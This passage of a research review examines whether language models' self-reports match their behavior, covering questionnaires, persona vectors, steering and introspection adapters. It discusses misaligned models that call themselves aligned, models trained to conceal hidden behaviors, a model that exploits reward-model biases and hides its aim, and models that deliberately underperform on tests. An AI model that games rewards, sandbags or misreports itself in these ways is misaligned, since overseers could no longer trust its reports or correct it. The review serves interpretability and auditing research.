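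A useful next step would be to ask models with implanted traits about AI agents in general. If the gambling model said that AI agents prefer risk, its answer "risk" about itself would be weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because fine-tuning might have made the word more likely whatever the subject. That explanation would be less plausible if the model attributed the preference only to itself. The same question might help with the misaligned models that call themselves aligned. They could be repeating the usual favorable description of an assistant, which training failed to displace.

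### Personality questionnaires and a fairer test

Most ordinary models have no implanted trait to ask about, so researchers often give them personality questionnaires written for people. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave twelve models questionnaires on self-regulation and on the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They compared the answers with behavior in tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model decides how many cards to turn over when some carry penalties. In another, it answers a moral dilemma and a user then disagrees.

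The questionnaire answers looked like a coherent personality. Post-trained models gave steadier answers than pre-trained ones, and their traits correlated much as they do in people, with self-regulation rising with conscientiousness and falling with neuroticism. But only about 24% of the links between traits and behavior were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction that human studies predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

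Han and colleagues then used prompts to give models an agreeable persona. The models rated themselves as much more agreeable, but their sycophancy hardly changed. A persona meant to increase self-regulation likewise changed the questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on risk-taking. These results show that a model can give a consistent account of its personality that predicts little about its behavior. They do not show that trained-in traits would be equally superficial, because a persona prompt is a much weaker intervention than fine-tuning.

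Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, reply that this was a weak test. Even in people, broad traits predict specific acts poorly, with correlations rarely above 0.20. The earlier study also gave the questionnaire and the tasks in separate conversations, so a model could not see its questionnaire answers while doing the tasks. The new study, which shares several researchers with the old one, asked eleven models about their attitudes and intentions toward the particular task, such as how carefully they meant to turn over cards. In people, such intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47.

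| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking with cards | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within one conversation, the average correlation for the first three tasks was 0.40, close to the human figure. Under the same conditions, the Big Five's correlation was at most 0.07 on each of these tasks, so Kocielnik and colleagues were right that the choice of questionnaire matters. The negative values for implicit bias mean that models that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them. This relationship was stable, but a developer who trusted the stated intention would be misled.

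Separating the conversations matters more for the question of character, because a stable trait should not depend on the model seeing its own earlier answers. For sycophancy, the self-reports stayed fairly consistent between the two arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but the behavior did not (−0.02). Having the questionnaire in the conversation seems to have influenced the behavior. Only two of the eleven models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across tasks when the conversations were separate. Llama 3.3 70B also predicted 0% sycophancy for every subject in Blandfort and Pawar's study, so a model that succeeds in one kind of test may fail in another.

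The reply's method also has a weakness. Kocielnik and colleagues varied a model's settings and the version of the questionnaire, then measured whether its self-reports and behavior changed together. A model that accurately reported a completely fixed trait would show no such correlation, because neither its reports nor its behavior would change. Some of the low correlations might therefore come from stable traits. This cannot explain the sycophancy result, though, because behavior did vary there and self-reports did not change with it.

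Kocielnik and colleagues gave the models 30 detailed character descriptions, which made self-reports more consistent between conversations in three quarters of the model-task combinations. But the descriptions did not restore the link between self-reports and behavior in any model that had lost it, and for honesty the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38. Training a character into a model is a stronger intervention than describing one in a prompt, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

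## What the network's internals show about self-reports

Questionnaires and behavioral tests only compare what a model writes in different conversations. Researchers can also look inside the network for the cause of a behavior, change that cause, and see whether the model's self-report changes too.

### Character traits in the activations

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a direction that researchers can add to the activations or subtract from them. The team fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on bad advice or insecure code, then searched 2.1 million features for those that had become more active.

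The feature that most strongly controls misalignment responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters in pre-training text, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their harmful answers. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though behavioral tests detected no misalignment at that level.

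The toxic persona feature is weaker evidence for a single character than its name suggests. Nine other features also controlled misalignment, and several of them involved sarcasm. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a satire feature did increase factual errors. No model's pattern of misbehavior matched that of any one feature, so the training seems to strengthen a mixture of traits.

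Persona vectors are a simpler way to find a trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that a researcher needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. From this, the researcher collects activations h from responses that show the trait and from responses that don't, and subtracts the averages:

v = mean(h | trait) − mean(h | no trait).

According to *The Persona Selection Model*, Chen and colleagues found such vectors in 2025 for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Training data, system prompts and examples in the prompt all shifted the same vectors. The "evil" vector could also be broken down into finer features, such as ones that respond to insults and psychological manipulation in pre-training text. Marks and colleagues caution that features left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features learned later,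 in which case researchers would find them disproportionately often.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether such a structure exists before any harmful training. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, any difference in the activations came from the description. For four unrelated subjects, these differences lay largely along the same few directions.

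When Nadaf removed these directions throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model raised the share to as much as 45.4%. Random directions had neither effect. However, removing the directions also kept the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, so the share may have fallen to zero partly because the model could not learn from the bad examples at all.

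These experiments are good evidence that one cause, or a few related ones, can drive a model's behavior on many subjects. They provide little evidence about self-reports because they measured how harmful the models' answers were, not how accurately the models described themselves. A model could draw on a toxic persona when it gives advice and still describe itself as a helpful assistant. Misaligned models that call themselves aligned may be doing this.

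Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues rewarded versions of o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving bad answers. The models then mentioned a "bad boy" persona in some of their reasoning, but not all of it. This unprompted self-description matched the models' conduct, which hints at a closer connection between the network's internals and its self-reports.

### One vector for the choice and the answer

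Bozoukov and colleagues tested how small a change to a model could produce an accurate self-report by putting a rank-one adapter on a single layer. At rank one, B is a single column and A a single row, so the adapter's output BAx is always a multiple of the vector B. The input x determines only the size of that multiple.

They then replaced the adapter with one of two constant steering vectors. The first was the main direction in which the adapter had changed the model's activations. They trained the second directly to make the responses in the fine-tuning data more likely. The table gives the share of self-aware answers for each method.

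| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Word game, "ring" | Word game, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one adapter, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector taken from the adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Bozoukov and colleagues report results from the best layer for each setting, which may slightly inflate the figures. Even so, a vector trained only to make a model choose gambles also makes it output "risk" when asked about its preferences, as we would expect if a behavior and its description were linked locally.

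Whether such an answer involves self-knowledge is less clear. Lindsey describes researchers stimulating a model's "love" neurons while asking what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because the stimulation makes that word likely. Lindsey therefore requires a metacognitive representation, meaning that the model must represent the state as its own before describing it. The risk vector could work the same way as the stimulation. The answer "risk" would then be grounded, since it depends on the same vector as the gambles, but the model would not need to represent its own tendency to gamble.

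Singh and colleagues make a similar point about a feature that responds to unusually large activations and makes the sentence "my activations were altered" more likely. The feature could produce reliable reports, but it would do so through the same kind of mechanism that detects ordinary things in a text.

Bozoukov and colleagues also compared the vectors for risk and insecure code, using two separately trained copies of Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular vectors. Vectors obtained by the same method had a similarity between −0.01 and 0.02. After they removed everything the risk vectors shared with the code vectors, the risk vectors still produced self-aware answers at least 92% of the time.

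Vectors for one behavior also had little effect on answers about the other. Risk vectors led to self-aware answers about code 18% to 22% of the time, and code vectors led to self-aware answers about risk 10% to 11% of the time. These results led Bozoukov and colleagues to suggest separate "self-aware personas".

The results do not establish this conclusion. The vectors came from training on gambles or on bad code, so they presumably encode risk or insecure code, not the act of reporting. Even a model with a single general ability to describe itself would need different content for each description. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes such an arrangement in models asked whether researchers had injected a concept into their activations. Different concepts triggered different early features, but these all acted on the same later features, which otherwise made the model answer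 "no". The study concerns momentary states, not learned behaviors, so it shows only that unrelated vectors can act on the same reporting mechanism.

Each copy of the model had also learned only one of the two behaviors, so neither had two trained behaviors for a single character to unite. A better test would be to train one model on both gambles and insecure code, then look for components whose removal stops the model from reporting either behavior but leaves both behaviors intact.

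The poor transfer between questions is more informative than the low similarity. If training on gambles had selected a generally reckless character, the model should often report writing insecure code. It did so at most 22% of the time, and some of those reports may reflect tendencies the model had before this training.

### Harm and risk apart from their descriptions

Weckauff and colleagues compared behavior with self-report more directly in their six misaligned models. They found a direction for harmful behavior by subtracting the average activations for harmless answers from those for harmful answers. They found a direction for self-assessment in the same way, using self-ratings as aligned and as misaligned. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in all six models. A classifier that could detect harmful answers from one model's activations also worked on the other models, but it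 could not reliably detect self-ratings of misalignment.

Weckauff and colleagues suggest that this separation may explain how a model can be harmful and still call itself aligned. But it cannot explain why only some of the models do this, because the directions were just as separate in the models whose self-reports matched their behavior. In those models, training may have changed behavior and self-description without one change causing the other.

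The analysis is preliminary, and near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence of separate causes. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The model also writes very different text in the two tasks, giving advice or opinions in one and often a single word or number in the other. Averaging over such different responses could make a shared cause earlier in the network hard to see.

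Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, dealt with part of this problem by making the same internal change during games and questionnaires. They built steering vectors for risk-taking from several sources and added them to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models played games in which they could turn over more cards or pump up a balloon further at the risk of losing their winnings. In separate conversations, they filled in a personality questionnaire and one about risky activities.

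The table shows how often a vector had a clearly larger effect than random vectors, counting each combination of method, model and test separately.

| Source of the vector | Changed behavior | Changed self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers or their personalities | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | Weakly and inconsistently |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

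Descriptions of a risk-taking person made the models describe themselves as risk-takers but did not make them take more risks. Task instructions seemed to affect both self-reports and behavior. However, after the researchers removed cues such as a preference for larger quantities, the instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behavior. When the researchers combined a vector for behavior with one for self-report and reversed one of them, the models' reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases.

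For ordinary models of this size, these results are strong evidence against a single risk-taking trait behind both their behavior in the games and their answers to the questionnaires. The results fit a persona answering in character, because the representation of a risk-taking person affected what the models said about themselves but had no clear effect on what they did.

These results are harder to reconcile with the gambling vectors trained by Bozoukov and colleagues, which did change self-reports. The two kinds of vector may encode different things. The gambles in Bozoukov and colleagues' training data state the odds and the sums of money in words, so the easiest way to learn them may be through the concept of risk. A vector built from choices in a card game might encode little more than a habit of picking larger numbers. Consistent with this, the vectors built from a model's own choices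 in one game had only 7% of their effect in the other. A model's self-reports may follow a behavior mainly when the model learns that behavior through a concept it can name.

### How a report becomes grounded

Atkinson and colleagues used the preference task with fictional characters to study how accurate self-reports develop during training. They trained an adapter on Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 characters and compared the model at two points in the same training run. They measured decision performance as the correlation between the weights the model uses and those it was meant to learn, and faithfulness as the correlation between the weights it uses and those it reports.

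| | After 1,000 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Decision performance | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Faithfulness | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model had learned most of the preferences well before it could report them, and its training never included a report. To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues switched off the adapter's layers in sequence and recorded when the preferences disappeared. At the later checkpoint, the preferences were stored five or six layers earlier in the network. They suggest that the model already has mechanisms for putting information into words, and that these can use a preference only if it appears early enough in the network.

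Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, failed to report its preferences after normal training. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate, but training only the later layers did not help. This is good evidence that where a model stores a preference affects whether it can report it.

The next experiment tested whether choosing and reporting use the same parts of the network. For each of 32 new characters, the researchers trained two small adapters on the same data, one built on the early checkpoint and the other on the late one. The model chose well with every adapter, but its reports were accurate only with those built on the late checkpoint.

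The researchers then increased each adapter's strength gradually from zero to full and estimated how much each component contributed to the model's choices and, separately, to its reports. The cosine similarity between each adapter's two sets of scores averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. As a check, the researchers kept only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

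This is more direct evidence of grounding than a match between words and behavior, because changing the shared components changes both the self-report and the behavior. But all the faithful adapters were built on one checkpoint and all the unfaithful ones on the other, so some other difference between the checkpoints might explain part of the gap. Within the early checkpoint alone, a character's similarity score correlated at only about 0.20 with the faithfulness of the report. The two groups' scores also overlapped, so the method cannot reliably classify a single model. Atkinson and colleagues note that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through an unrelated process.

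The result also concerns the narrow preferences of fictional characters, such as how Gregor Samsa weighs noise against price when he chooses a washing machine, rather than the model's own traits. The experiment adds to the idea of a local link by suggesting that the network may store each preference separately but use common mechanisms to describe them.

### One adapter for many hidden behaviors

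If models have a common reporting mechanism, it should be possible to strengthen it once through training and then use it for behaviors not included in that training. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama 3.3 70B in *Introspection Adapters*. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of the model, each with a known behavior, such as downplaying fire risks or always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained a single additional adapter across these copies so that each copy described its own behavior when asked. A further stage of training favored accurate reports over invented ones.

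The main test used 56 models whose developers had trained them not to confess their concerning behaviors. With the adapter attached, 50 of the models described their hidden behavior correctly at least once. The adapter had never been trained on these models, and different methods had produced their behaviors, so it seems to have learned something fairly general about reporting.

"At least once" is a weak standard, though, because the adapter also produces many false reports, often attributing behaviors from its own training set to models that do not have them. When the researchers applied a version of it to two models that deliberately underperform on tests, 33% of the answers claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance, as did 15.8% of the answers from comparable models without that behavior.

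The adapter might also be introspecting itself, reading the effects of fine-tuning in a way the original model could not. Shenoy and colleagues think it mostly brings out knowledge the model already has. In Qwen3-14B, a rank-one adapter on a single layer achieved about 69% of the full adapter's performance, and even a constant vector more than doubled the rate of correct reports. These results suggest that the information is easy to reach, but they do not establish privileged access, and Shenoy and colleagues do not claim introspection in that strict sense.

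Their test most relevant to the question of character used a model with 52 related behaviors that all served one hidden aim. Its developers had trained it to exploit the biases of a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Across 100 questions, the model admitted to 16 of the behaviors with the adapter and 2 without it. It never said it was trying to get high scores from the reward model.

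The model's failure to name its aim is only modest evidence that it had no representation of that aim. An integrated character that knew itself should have been able to name the aim, since it explains all the separate habits. But the adapter had learned to report one behavior per model, and its training may have favored specific habits over the reason behind them. The model's earlier training in concealment could also have hidden the aim more effectively than the individual behaviors.

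The model admitted to 16 behaviors, one of which its developers had not directly trained. It had extended its exploitation of the reward model to a new case, so its behavior was more unified than its description of itself. An auditor with only the self-reports would have had a partly accurate list of habits but would still have needed to work out what connected them. An auditor could also mistakenly invent a single motive for habits that training had implanted separately.
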